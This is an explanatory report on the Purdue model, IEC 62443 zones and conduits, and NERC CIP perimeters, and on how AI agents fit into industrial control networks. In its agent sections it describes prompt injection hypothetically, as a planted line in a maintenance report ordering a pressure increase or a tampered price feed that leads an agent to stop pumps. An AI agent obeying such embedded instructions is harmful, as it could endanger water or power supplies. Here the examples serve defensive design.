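# Network segmentation standards for industrial control systems and access for AI agents

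## Industrial control networks, the Purdue model and what AI agents need

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the valves in a refinery or the switches on a power line. Information technology (IT) is the office systems that handle documents, orders and payments. Companies that run both usually keep them on separate networks. They also divide the OT network further, so that a fault or intrusion in one part does not spread to the next. Dividing a network into parts and allowing only listed traffic between them is called segmentation.

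Most plants draw on one of three frameworks to decide where to divide their networks. The Purdue reference model sorts systems into numbered levels by function. The international standard IEC 62443 groups equipment into zones and controls the paths, or conduits, between them. In North America, the NERC CIP standards require an electronic security perimeter around the more important control systems of the power grid. All three were developed before companies had AI agents, which are most useful when they can reach many systems at once.

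### One pump and its network

In a town's water supply, a pump pushes water into the mains. A sensor on the outlet pipe measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer. The PLC compares the reading with a setpoint, the pressure it has to hold, such as five bar. It speeds up the pump's motor when the pressure is too low and slows it down when the pressure is too high. The sensor, PLC and motor form a control loop, which ordinarily works without human involvement. Such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from the US standards institute NIST.

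One level up, an operator watches a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows pressure, motor speed and alarms, and enters a new setpoint when the town's needs change. If the pumps are spread across a district, the screen is part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, whose central server polls each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. A database called the historian stores each measurement with its time. The data then goes to the business network, where planners track the pump's running hours and accountants track its electricity use.

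The planner needs only read access, which is permission to receive data from a system. The operator moves the setpoint, which requires write access, or permission to change a system's settings or issue commands to it. Much OT equipment does little to enforce this distinction. Modbus, the most widely used protocol in industrial control according to *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025), lets one machine read and write memory addresses in another. It has neither authentication nor encryption (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025, *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*). Unless something blocks its messages, a machine that can reach the PLC over Modbus can issue commands to it.

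Restarting a frozen mail server in an office delays the staff by an hour, but restarting the PLC interrupts the town's water, and a wrong setpoint can burst a main. Owners often have to plan OT outages days or weeks ahead, and they test software updates at length before installing them, so known weaknesses stay open for a long time. NIST's guide also limits what defenders can do: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of priorities as inverted for the power grid. A bank puts confidentiality first and availability last, while a substation puts availability first, because a delay of seconds can damage equipment or make the grid unstable.

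A fault in one industrial system can also spread to others, even without an attack. In an example from NIST, the microwave link behind a transmission company's SCADA system fails, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance grows into a blackout that can affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

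Owners can rarely rebuild the devices themselves, so they protect the network perimeter instead. Rodda and Mavroudis call this the "walled garden" approach. They consider it pragmatic because changing the equipment may cost far too much, but they also see a single point of failure, since an intruder who gets past the perimeter finds defenceless devices behind it. Owners usually address this by dividing the network into smaller zones, most often based on the Purdue levels.

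### The levels and the equipment between them

The table shows where the pump and its surroundings sit on the levels as security specialists now draw them. The buffer between levels 3 and 4, which many call level 3.5, was added later.

| Level | Function | Device in the pump example | Typical data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Physical process | Pressure sensor, pump motor | Pressure reading goes up to the PLC |
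| 1 | Local control | PLC | Speed command goes down to the motor, status goes up |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's HMI, SCADA server | New setpoint goes down, alarms and measurements come up |
| 3 | Site-wide operations | Historian | Time-stamped measurements arrive from level 2 and a copy goes up to the buffer |
| 3.5 | Buffer (DMZ) | Copy of the historian | Level 3 delivers data, level 4 collects it |
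| 4 | Business network at the site | Maintenance planning system | Running hours come in, work orders go out to staff |
| 5 | Corporate network | Company reporting server | Monthly water and energy totals come in from every site |

A firewall is a device or program that checks traffic between two networks and lets through only what its rules permit. NIST recommends rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. Practice varies most for traffic leaving the control network, and NIST advises owners to make the rules for it as strict as those for incoming traffic.

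The buffer is a demilitarized zone (DMZ), a small network between the business and control sides. Connections from either side end there. The historian sends its copy to a server in the DMZ and the planner's software fetches it from that server, so the two never connect directly. People connect in a similar way through a jump host, a tightly secured computer that is usually in the DMZ. An outside engineer must log in to it before opening a second session to a control system.

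A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall because it can pass traffic in only one direction. If the waterworks puts one between levels 2 and 3, the historian still receives every reading, but an intruder at level 3 or above has no path through it to the PLC. Legitimate commands from those levels can't pass through it either.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off equipment, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. At the waterworks, it might cut power to the motor at eight bar, whatever the PLC is doing. These systems traditionally had no connection to the rest of the control network, though NIST notes that some modern versions exchange data with it.

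### From an integrated factory to a divided network

The Purdue levels came out of a committee on computer-integrated manufacturing and were not designed to keep intruders out. Theodore Williams led the project at Purdue University, and steel and paper companies from the United States and Canada took part. According to *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM* by Rathwell, a member of the original team, Williams edited the committee's report in May 1988, and the Instrument Society of America published it as a book in October 1989. Williams's second book, on the wider Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), followed in 1992, which is why some accounts date the model to the 1990s.

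The committee wanted plant systems to be connected. Van Haren and Williams's 1990 paper, *A Reference Model for Computer Integrated Manufacturing*, set out the goal of a "completely integrated plant information system", with a fast plant-wide network and live data for any employee with a need to know. The book's first chapter, reproduced on the PERA website as *Why a CIM Reference Model*, lists data security as a database goal alongside access for every user with a need, but does not link security to the model's levels.

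Van Haren and Williams had other reasons for a hierarchy. Levels break a large control problem into smaller ones and limit the authority of each part. They also separate slow planning from fast reaction, because lower levels plan over shorter periods and must respond faster. Decisions belong at the lowest possible level, where the information is most complete and most recent. Most such designs give each module a single supervisor. Modules at the same level may exchange information, but Van Haren and Williams saw no theoretical basis for letting them command each other.

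PERA (2001), a handbook on the wider architecture, assigns duties to each level by the same logic. Level 4 draws up the production schedule, level 3 works out the details for its own area, level 2 turns them into setpoints, and level 1 holds the process to those setpoints. Production data moves back up through the levels. The management layer at the top has no control duties.

The ISA-95 committee then formalised the levels in 2000 in a standard that is now IEC 62264. Its purpose is to support integration between the factory and the enterprise, according to Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent* (2022). Another committee, ISA-99, brought the levels into security, and its work became part of IEC 62443. Mustard's *Excerpt #2*, from a book on industrial cybersecurity, traces both histories and finds that most automation professionals know the hierarchy only from these standards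 and have little grasp of the principles behind it.

According to *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the training organisation SANS Institute, security people took up the Purdue model because devices lower down have more influence over the process and fewer protections of their own, so a drawing of the levels shows where to add defences. The line between levels 3 and 4 mattered most. Owners once left an "air gap" there, with no connection at all, but put in firewalls and DMZs when the business side wanted more data. SANS grants that the model was "never intended to be a cybersecurity reference model", but also describes its original purpose as managing the segmentation between enterprise and industrial networks. That description fits the early texts badly, since their purpose was to join the two sides.

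The ban on skipping levels is a security convention, not part of the hierarchy itself. Mustard considers it acceptable for a sensor at level 0 to send data straight to a condition-monitoring program at level 3, provided the designer secures the link. In his reading, the hierarchy does require that each level can keep running without the one above. The pump must hold its pressure when the SCADA server fails, and the waterworks must run when the business network is down. Moving a program to the cloud changes where it runs but not its function, so its level stays the same.

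Specialists disagree about whether the Purdue model still describes real networks. At the S4 industrial security conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of IT and OT had made it obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that it was "probably dead" as a network architecture, but defended the layering as a record of why engineers created a hierarchy. SANS favored keeping the model as a way to classify equipment.

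Government guidance still uses the Purdue model. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which calls the model "still a widely accepted framework" and sorts the uses of AI by its levels. Researchers use the model too, and Brown and colleagues built their simulator for systems that follow it. But Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues (2026) report that specialists increasingly treat it as a baseline, because strict boundaries between levels are hard to maintain once a grid depends on cloud services and outside parties. For example, companies called aggregators coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries over the internet, through connections that cross several levels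 and bypass the traditional OT boundary. For such cases, Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues prefer the risk-based zones of IEC 62443.

The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the agencies endorse the model as a way of understanding how OT and IT systems relate, while the researchers doubt it as a plan for connecting them. An engineer can still call a device "level 2" even if the network no longer enforces the boundary above that level.

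### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, without a person approving each step. The tools are ordinary programs and connections that let the agent, for example, query a database, fill in a form in the maintenance system or send a command to a SCADA server. CISA defines agents more broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own, with or without a language model.

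Older industrial AI fits the Purdue levels fairly well. CISA finds predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, close to the data they use. For example, a small model inside a PLC can spot abnormal readings, and one at level 3 can use historian data to estimate when a machine will need repair. The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Agents appear in the agencies' table only on the business side, where they improve workflows between business and engineering.

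The pump example shows why an owner would want to give an agent access to more systems. With the pressure readings alone, the agent can report that the pump is performing poorly. Vibration records from the historian can indicate a worn bearing, and the maintenance system lists the bearing's age and whether a spare is in stock. If the agent can also read the level in the town's storage tank and the price of electricity, it can pick the cheapest night on which the tank can supply the town without the pump. These steps require only read access. With write access to the planning system, the agent can book the crew, and with write access to the SCADA server, it can lower the setpoint to reduce wear on the bearing until they arrive.

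Much of the value of connecting an AI agent to several systems comes from combining their data. Four systems make six possible pairs and eight make twenty-eight, so the number of questions that need two sources grows faster than the number of connections. Many of those pairs will be useless, but the useful ones usually span more than one Purdue level. In this case, the agent needs data from the PLC at level 1 up to the business systems at level 4.

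The ideal of Williams's committee was a fully automated plant, "staffed by agents (human or machines whose decisions are effectively computable)". The committee separated functions that people could write down as mathematics or a program from functions that called for human innovation, which it left to people. An AI agent that reads a mechanic's free-text notes and weighs them against a vibration trend does work that the committee would probably have left to people.

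It also strains the hierarchy for a reason unrelated to intruders, because the PLC has two supervisors if the agent and the operator can both change the pump's setpoint. Mustard's test is easier to meet. Business software may calculate the best setpoint as long as the control loop stays local and the pump keeps running when the software above it stops communicating. An agent that sends a setpoint to level 2 and leaves the rest to the PLC would pass.

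The security objection is harder to answer because of prompt injection, in which text that an AI model reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a contractor's report in the maintenance system contains a line telling any software that reads it to raise the pressure to nine bar. A human planner would find the line odd, but an agent might act on it. If the agent has write access to the SCADA server, text entered at level 4 could then lead to a command at level 1. A firewall that checks only addresses and ports would let the traffic through because it comes from a permitted machine and uses a permitted port. CISA lists prompt injection as a security risk specific to AI, and compromise of the OT network as a possible result.

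In January 2026, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of its OT guide and proposed new or expanded advice on AI, cloud services and zero trust, an approach that checks each request instead of trusting a machine because of its place in the network. Meanwhile, plant owners have to decide what to connect. They may be able to fit agents to their existing boundaries, for example by giving an agent copies of the data to read and passing its proposals through a point they control. Agents may instead get access through exceptions to segmentation rules, recorded or not, such as a firewall rule added for a trial or a supplier's connection that nobody closes afterwards.

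## How IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the series and develops most of it with the International Society of Automation (ISA). Zeischke (2026), in *IEC 62443*, groups the parts by whether they address the plant's owner, the integrator who assembles the system, or the manufacturer of its components.

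Two parts of IEC 62443 govern segmentation. IEC 62443-3-2 (2020) gives a procedure for dividing a plant and deciding how much protection each division needs. IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) lists the technical requirements for each level of protection.

A zone groups assets by shared security requirements, unlike a Purdue level. ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a "logical grouping of communication channels", where a channel is one link between assets. A conduit can hold several links, such as the historian's data feed and an engineer's remote session, if they need the same protection. Firewalls often enforce a conduit's rules, but the conduit covers all permitted traffic between the zones, whatever device carries it.

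The procedure specifies what owners must decide but not how. The introduction to the 3-2 text, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), says that there is "no simple recipe" and that every owner has a different tolerance for risk. Two utilities with identical pumps could therefore follow the steps correctly and define different zones.

### The seven steps at a water utility

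A fictional town utility treats river water and pumps it into a reservoir. Its engineers follow the seven steps of IEC 62443-3-2. Bhole's *Adapting the IEC 62443 Standard for Representation in JSON* paraphrases the standard's requirements one at a time in a file named *IEC 62443 3-2*.

The first step is to define the system under consideration by drawing its perimeter and listing every access point, using equipment inventories and network diagrams. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) recommends including everything from the field sensors up to the DMZ, as well as any cloud service that performs an OT function. A utility following this advice would therefore end its system at the DMZ and treat the link from the business network as an access point. *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (Klarer and Schlehuber,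 2022) advises checking the draft early with the people responsible for each essential function, because a later correction can force the project to start over.

The next step is a first risk assessment. Risk is the likelihood of an incident multiplied by its consequence, but at this stage the engineers set the likelihood to one. They assume an intruder succeeds and consider only the worst result. On the alliance's example scale, an outage of more than seven days at one site, a loss above $500 million or a death counts as a high consequence. An outage of less than a day or an injury that needs only first aid counts as low.

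The engineers then group the assets into zones, often along the Purdue levels. Control equipment must be in separate zones from business systems. Safety equipment should have its own zone, and if that is impossible, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Maintenance laptops and other temporarily connected devices should also be separate, as should wireless devices and anything that connects through an outside network. For a plant already in operation, Klarer and Schlehuber suggest starting with a DMZ between all the office IT and all the OT. Owners can make finer divisions as maintenance windows permit.

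The utility ends up with six zones. The target levels in the table are illustrative and run from 1 to 4.

| Zone | Contents | Worst case if an intruder controls it | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (B) | Billing, maintenance planning, office computers | Bills go out late | Set by the IT department |
| DMZ (D) | Copy of the historian, jump host | The business side loses its plant data | 2 |
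| Plant operations (O) | Historian, scheduling server | Bad schedules reach both control zones | 2 |
| Treatment control (T) | PLCs and screens for filters and chlorine | Unsafe water reaches the town | 3 |
| Pumping control (P) | PLCs and screens for the pumps and reservoir | The reservoir runs dry | 2 |
| Safety shutdown (S) | Separate sensors and valves that stop chlorine dosing | Dosing continues at a dangerous level | 3 |

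Two-way conduits join B to D, D to O, O to T and O to P. A one-way conduit carries status from S to T, so the operators can see whether the shutdown system is ready but nothing in T can change the system. No conduit joins B to O or T to P.

The fourth step compares the result of the first assessment with the risk the owner is willing to tolerate. If the worst case is tolerable, the owner can go straight to documentation. The alliance considers this unlikely unless the consequences are so small that the plant would not need safety systems.

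Otherwise the engineers carry out a detailed assessment of each zone and conduit. They list threats and known weaknesses, rate the consequence and likelihood as if there were no protection, and set a target security level. Then they rate the risk again with the existing protection in place. Suppose the utility scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 3 and tolerates a product of up to 3. For P, the engineers consider an intruder who steals a supplier's password and stops the pumps. They rate the consequence 2 and the unprotected likelihood 3, which gives a risk of 6. The firewall between O and P lowers the likelihood to 2 and the risk to 4, which is still too high. A firewall that also inspects the commands might lower the likelihood to 1 and the risk to 2. The engineers could also move an asset to a better protected zone.

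The sixth step is to write a cyber security requirements specification. It contains drawings that assign every asset to a zone or conduit, as well as the threat assumptions, applicable regulations and tolerable risk.

In the last step, the managers responsible for the process must review and approve the results, because the people who carry out the assessment usually have no authority to accept risk on the company's behalf. If a risk is still above the tolerable level, the company can reduce it further, transfer it (for example, to an insurer) or accept it. The company normally sets the tolerable level as well, so the procedure itself provides no outside check on managers who accept too much risk. Some exceptions to segmentation arise from these accepted risks.

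### Security levels

A security level describes the kind of attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand. In Zeischke's summary, level 1 protects against accidents and careless staff, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, such as standard malware. Level 3 protects against sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against a state with very large resources. Higher levels cost more and can interfere with control, so an owner has good reason not to put every zone at level 4.

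The standard uses the same scale for three kinds of level. The target level comes from the risk assessment. The capability level is what a component or system can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is the protection the zone has in operation. In Zeischke's example, a zone has a target of level 3, but its controller can provide only level 2. Stricter segmentation or a firewall in front of the controller can make up the difference, so the zone as a whole achieves level 3.

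Such a substitute is called a compensating countermeasure. The contents of the 3-3 text, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), list these countermeasures among the principles common to all its requirements, along with least privilege, which means giving each user only the access the job needs. For instance, if a workstation cannot lock its screen automatically, the owner can restrict entry to the room and audit its use. Manufacturers sometimes recommend substitutes. A table in SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)* gives system-level measures for functions that include authorisation and session locks.

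Old plants depend heavily on this approach. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), in its part on owners' security programs, notes that control systems can last more than twenty years and that most older ones meet only some of the requirements.

### The seven foundational requirements

IEC 62443-3-3 sorts its technical requirements into seven groups, called foundational requirements. Identification and authentication control establishes who or what is connecting. Use control limits what each user may do, and restricted data flow limits which traffic may pass between parts of the network. System integrity protects software and data from corruption. The other three are data confidentiality, timely response to events, and resource availability.

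A target level can be one number or a list of seven, one for each requirement. The utility might set T at (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3) for identification, use control, integrity, confidentiality, data flow, response and availability, in that order. Confidentiality gets a 1 because the chlorine readings are hardly secret, and integrity gets a 3 because a forged command could hurt people.

The IEC 62443 rules on identification and use control already cover software, because the standard counts a software process (a running program) as a user, along with people and devices. Bhole's second file, *IEC 62443 3-3*, shows how the requirements increase with the security level. The table lists the requirements that matter most for an agent.

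| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify software processes | Not required | Required, group identity possible | Each has a unique identity | As level 3 |
| Protect software credentials in hardware | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Control access from untrusted networks | Monitor and manage | Deny unless an assigned role approves | As level 2 | As level 2 |
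| Enforce permissions | Basic enforcement | Covers people, software and devices | Adds supervisor override | Adds dual approval for high-impact actions |

Only level 4 requires dual approval, in which a second person must confirm an action that could seriously affect the process. Some products lack it. *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for the widely used SCADA product WinCC OA, marks both dual approval and supervisor override as "Fail".

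Trend Micro lists four requirements for restricted data flow: network segmentation, protection of zone boundaries, limits on general person-to-person communication, and separation of applications. The boundary requirement matters most here. The Art of Service's *Zone Boundary Protection* restates it as a requirement that the system be able to monitor and control traffic at zone boundaries, deny it by default, and raise an alarm when something tries to cross without permission.

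Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, treat identification, use control and restricted data flow as separate decisions. On the conduit between O and P, restricted data flow determines whether the scheduling server may reach the pump controllers at all. Identification confirms that the connection comes from the scheduling server, and use control determines whether that server may only read a pump's status or also stop the pump. Use control is easy to skip because Modbus does not enforce it. An identity check at the boundary can admit a session, but it cannot distinguish reads from writes once the session is open. Medam and Quinelato therefore enforce use control at the conduit when the controller cannot.

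They also point out that a security level does not select a firewall rule. From P's target of 2, an engineer knows how strong the protection should be, but not which machines may send which commands. To fill this gap, Medam and Quinelato worked by hand from threats to rules for a car maker's plant. They derived 23 rules from 24 security goals, and the rules covered 11 of the 13 goals in scope. The exercise was done on paper, so it shows that an engineer can trace rules back to risks, but not that the rules stop attacks.

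### What the agent is in this scheme

The utility wants an AI agent to schedule its pumps by electricity price and reservoir level. The agent needs price forecasts, which arrive in B, and reservoir levels, which the historian in O holds. It also needs write access to the pump schedule in P. IEC 62443 was not written with such software in mind, and the agent could go in several places in the zone drawing.

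The server that runs the agent is an asset, so the utility must assign it to a zone. The obvious choice is O, which already holds the reservoir data and has a conduit to P. The agent would then be subject to O's target level of 2 and the existing firewall rules. The utility would still have to reassess O, because an intruder there could now take over a program that reads outside information and controls pumps. Putting the agent in B would be hard to justify, since a program that decides when pumps run has a control function even on an office server.

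Many agents rely on a model in a supplier's data centre. Under the alliance's advice on cloud services, that model would be part of the system under consideration because it performs an OT function. The rule on devices that connect through outside networks would put it in a separate zone, so the drawing would have a seventh zone and a new conduit to assess. Zone placement determines which machines the agent can reach, but not what it may do on them.

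If the agent is a user, it gets an account with permissions, which could let it read reservoir levels and write start and stop times for the pumps but not access T. At level 2 it could share a group identity with other programs. The utility would do better to give it a unique identity, as level 3 requires, because otherwise the log might not show whether the agent or the old scheduling program stopped a pump. Since none of the utility's zones has a target of 4, the standard would not require a second person to approve the agent's commands.

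An account works best for a program with a fixed job. Belliardi (2026) warned in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that "agents can change roles". Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for the series but was expressing a personal view. If the utility later has the same agent order chemicals and adjust dosing, its account could accumulate the permissions for every job. Accounts also don't prevent prompt injection, because a manipulated agent still logs in with valid credentials.

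The agent also acts partly as a conduit, connecting zones that the engineers meant to keep apart. No conduit joins B and P, but a price forecast that arrives in B now influences when the pumps in P run. The forecast passes from B through D to O over permitted links, and the agent interprets it and sends a command to P. Under ISA's definition the agent is not a conduit, because it composes new messages instead of just carrying them.

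If the utility treats the agent as a conduit, it has to specify what may pass through. The inputs could be 24 hourly prices and the reservoir level, and the output a list of start and stop times. Programs on both sides of the agent would reject anything else, including free text. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *OT Security Dozen Part 3* advises owners to avoid simple proxies (programs that relay traffic between networks) in the DMZ because they can "blindly pass on exploits". An agent misled by prompt injection could do the same.

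These classifications are compatible, and the utility needs all of them. An owner who records only the server's zone may forget to limit its commands, and one who only creates an account may overlook the new route from B to P. According to ISASecure, the series defines an industrial control system to include personnel as well as hardware and software, so the definition gives no reason to choose one classification over another.

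IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), numbered IEC PAS 62443-1-6, deals with a similar problem in connected industrial devices, where a single device can combine functions from different security zones. It recommends assigning the functions to zones, and linking the zones with conduits, "in a virtual sense" as well as a physical one. The utility could divide its agent the same way. One program in D would collect prices, the model in O would propose a schedule, and a small program in P would check the schedule before passing it to the PLCs.

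### Reynolds's case that the standard already suffices

Owners who follow the existing standard "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI features built into control products, according to Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA. He was speaking in May 2026 in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. Zones and conduits permit only the communication that the owner has explicitly allowed, so the boundary blocks an AI feature that tries to contact something outside its zone without permission.

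The argument is strong where nobody intended to connect an AI system. Suppose a supplier adds an AI assistant to the utility's SCADA software in a routine update, and the assistant tries to send plant data to an outside server. The firewall would block the connection because no rule allows it, even if the firewall cannot recognise the program as AI. Control's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* also argues that the foundational requirements should not change. Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of surveyed organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits Reynolds's view that familiar controls would help, but the breaches were in business systems, and the figures do not show how many organisations without a breach lacked the same controls.

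Reynolds's argument is about traffic that leaves a zone. An AI feature inside the SCADA server in P can command the pump controllers without crossing a conduit, so the boundary does not restrict it. The scheduling agent is a harder test because the utility wants its traffic to cross the boundary.

Suppose the firewall lets the agent's server in O send Modbus commands to the controllers in P. Someone tampers with the price feed so that it shows free electricity from six in the evening, and the agent stops the pumps until then. The reservoir runs low during the afternoon, when demand is high. Default denial doesn't block the agent's commands, because they come from an approved server and the agent has logged in properly. It still keeps the agent out of T and S, which confines the damage to the water supply.

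A second rule of the kind Medam and Quinelato propose would help a little. The firewall could inspect the Modbus commands and allow writes only to the schedule. This would keep the agent from changing a pump's pressure setpoint, but the agent could still stop the pump, because stopping pumps is part of its job. The utility needs a rule about the process itself, such as a ban on stopping the last running pump while the reservoir is less than 60% full. The standard lets the utility add such a rule as a countermeasure, but the engineers have to work it out from their risk assessment.

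Others in the same article go further than Reynolds. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, a supplier of secure remote access, recommends denying AI tools direct access to production equipment and requiring a person to approve the changes they suggest. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, which makes control systems, notes that unexpected changes can be a sign of compromise even when they come through an authenticated account. Under IEC 62443, an owner could adopt both recommendations as extra countermeasures, although the use control requirements do not make them mandatory at the utility's target levels.

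### Revisions and new texts on AI

ISA addressed AI directly in November 2025 in its position paper *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*. The paper lists prompt injection among the new forms of attack, along with excessive agency, where an AI system has more freedom to act than its task needs. ISA acknowledges "a lack of clear standards" for machine learning and presents IEC 62443 as a flexible framework for current and future weaknesses. The paper contains no rules for where an agent belongs or what it may do. CISA's guidance also covers agents, but it is advice and not part of the IEC 62443 series.

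Several parts of IEC 62443 are changing. ISA and IEC both published additions in December 2025, including the specification on connected devices and ISA's technical report on the day-to-day running of a plant's protection. Belliardi's list from May 2026 includes new editions in progress for the 3-3 requirements, the overview of the series and the part on owners' security programs, but not the 3-2 procedure. A draft European amendment, ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the component requirements, including those on use control.

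A separate series, IEC 63718, will cover industrial agents and multi-agent systems. Belliardi lists five initial parts. The first, on fundamentals, is in progress, and those on development, application, design patterns and performance indicators are in preparation. Belliardi considers security standards for manufacturing that relies heavily on AI more urgent than the corresponding functional safety standards, and further behind.

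Belliardi also notes that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, so engineers struggle to estimate how often it will go wrong and may be unable to reproduce an incident. The detailed risk assessment depends on such an estimate, but the first assessment sets the likelihood to one. The utility could keep that assumption for its agent and plan for the worst command that the agent's permissions allow. With write access to the pump schedule alone, the worst result is an empty reservoir. If the agent could also write to T, the worst result would be unsafe water, unless S stopped the dosing in time.

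## How NERC CIP draws electronic security perimeters

IEC 62443 lets owners decide how much risk to accept, but companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States have less freedom because the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that NERC can enforce an approved standard under FERC's oversight, and that FERC can also enforce it independently.

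NERC proposes penalties for violations and FERC staff review them, according to *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability* (Ramlatchan, 2026). Regional organisations such as ReliabilityFirst audit the companies, and FERC has also run its own CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016 (FERC, 2025). Each requirement has a severity scale for violations. Under the newest text, failing to block unneeded traffic at the perimeter is a severe violation, while permitting needed traffic without recording the reason ranks one level lower.

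### How CIP-002 ranks control systems

A fictional transmission company runs its lines from one control centre. Operators there open and close circuit breakers at distant substations through a SCADA server. The company wants an AI agent to read alarms, weather forecasts and repair records after a storm and work out which breakers to close first.

Under CIP-002, the company must identify the computers that matter to the Bulk Electric System (BES), the high-voltage grid. The basic unit is the BES Cyber Asset, which NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) defines as a programmable device whose loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when needed, so a server still qualifies if malware could sit in it unnoticed for a year before opening a breaker. The company also cannot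 exclude a server on the grounds that a second one would take over.

The SCADA server meets the test because a false command can open a breaker in seconds, while a server that compiles monthly reports does not. The company then groups the BES Cyber Assets that work together into BES Cyber Systems and rates each system's impact by its facility. Major control centres are high impact. Larger control centres, large substations and large generators are medium impact, and everything else is low, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*. FERC's audit staff remind companies that a control centre operating more than 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection is at least medium impact, and that small solar plants and batteries count towards the total.

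The rating affects agents because CIP-005, the perimeter standard, exempts companies that have only low-impact systems. An agent at a small wind farm would come under the lighter rules in CIP-003. *CIP Roadmap* (Georgoulis) reports NERC's finding that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems. The practitioner's blog NERD CIP (2017) criticised the method for rating a computer by its facility's importance to the grid rather than by the computer's own effect on operations.

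### What CIP-005 requires at the boundary

CIP-005-7 is the version in force. FERC approved its successor, CIP-005-8, on 19 March 2026 in Order No. 919, along with ten other revised standards. The revision is mainly meant to accommodate virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share physical hardware. NERC's *CIP-005-8* keeps most of the existing duties. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025) summarises the existing duties for remote access.

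| Subject | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | High- and medium-impact systems on a routable network must be inside an electronic security perimeter (ESP) | An ESP must protect those systems |
| Traffic | Company controls outside connections at an access point on the network border | Company permits only needed traffic and records why, at whatever point suits its design |
| Remote access by people | Intermediate System, encryption, multi-factor authentication | Same, with limits on what the Intermediate System may share with control systems |
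| Supplier sessions | Company must be able to find and cut them | Same |
| Shared hardware | No specific rules | Company must restrict access to the interfaces that configure it |

A routable protocol, such as the internet protocol, can carry messages from one network to another. If the control centre's historian sends data to the business network, the company must specifically permit that connection, record the reason, and block everything else. CIP-005-8 makes an exception for time-critical messages between protective relays, which may have to trip a breaker within a fraction of a second. Ordinary SCADA traffic does not qualify because, as NERC's drafters note, it typically runs on cycles of two seconds or more and can tolerate the delay that a firewall adds. An agent's commands would probably not qualify either, for the same reason.

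An engineer who connects from home has to go through an Intermediate System, which serves the same purpose as the jump host described earlier. The engineer proves their identity with at least two factors, such as a password and a token. Encryption protects the session up to the Intermediate System but need not continue beyond it, so the company can inspect the traffic on its way to the control systems. High-impact systems and medium-impact control centres also need a way to detect malicious traffic entering or leaving the perimeter.

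The company must also be able to see which supplier sessions are active and disable them, whether a person or a program is connected. A firewall's table of open connections can serve as evidence that the company can see active sessions. A similar rule covers suppliers' connections to the systems that control electronic and physical access.

### When the new rules start

NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) makes the revised standards mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after FERC's order takes effect. FERC set the order's effective date at 26 May 2026, so the standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists the same date. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but that is less than 24 months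 after the order took effect.

Companies may switch earlier, on one of three dates set by the same calculation using 6, 12 or 18 months. They must comply with the old versions until the date they choose and tell their regional organisation within 15 days after it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | First early-adoption date |
| 1 July 2027 | Second early-adoption date |
| 1 January 2028 | Third early-adoption date |
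| 1 July 2028 | CIP-005-8, CIP-004-8 and CIP-002-8 become mandatory |
| 1 October 2028 | CIP-015-1, on monitoring inside the perimeter, becomes mandatory |
| 1 July 2029 | CIP-003-11, with stronger rules for low-impact systems, becomes mandatory |
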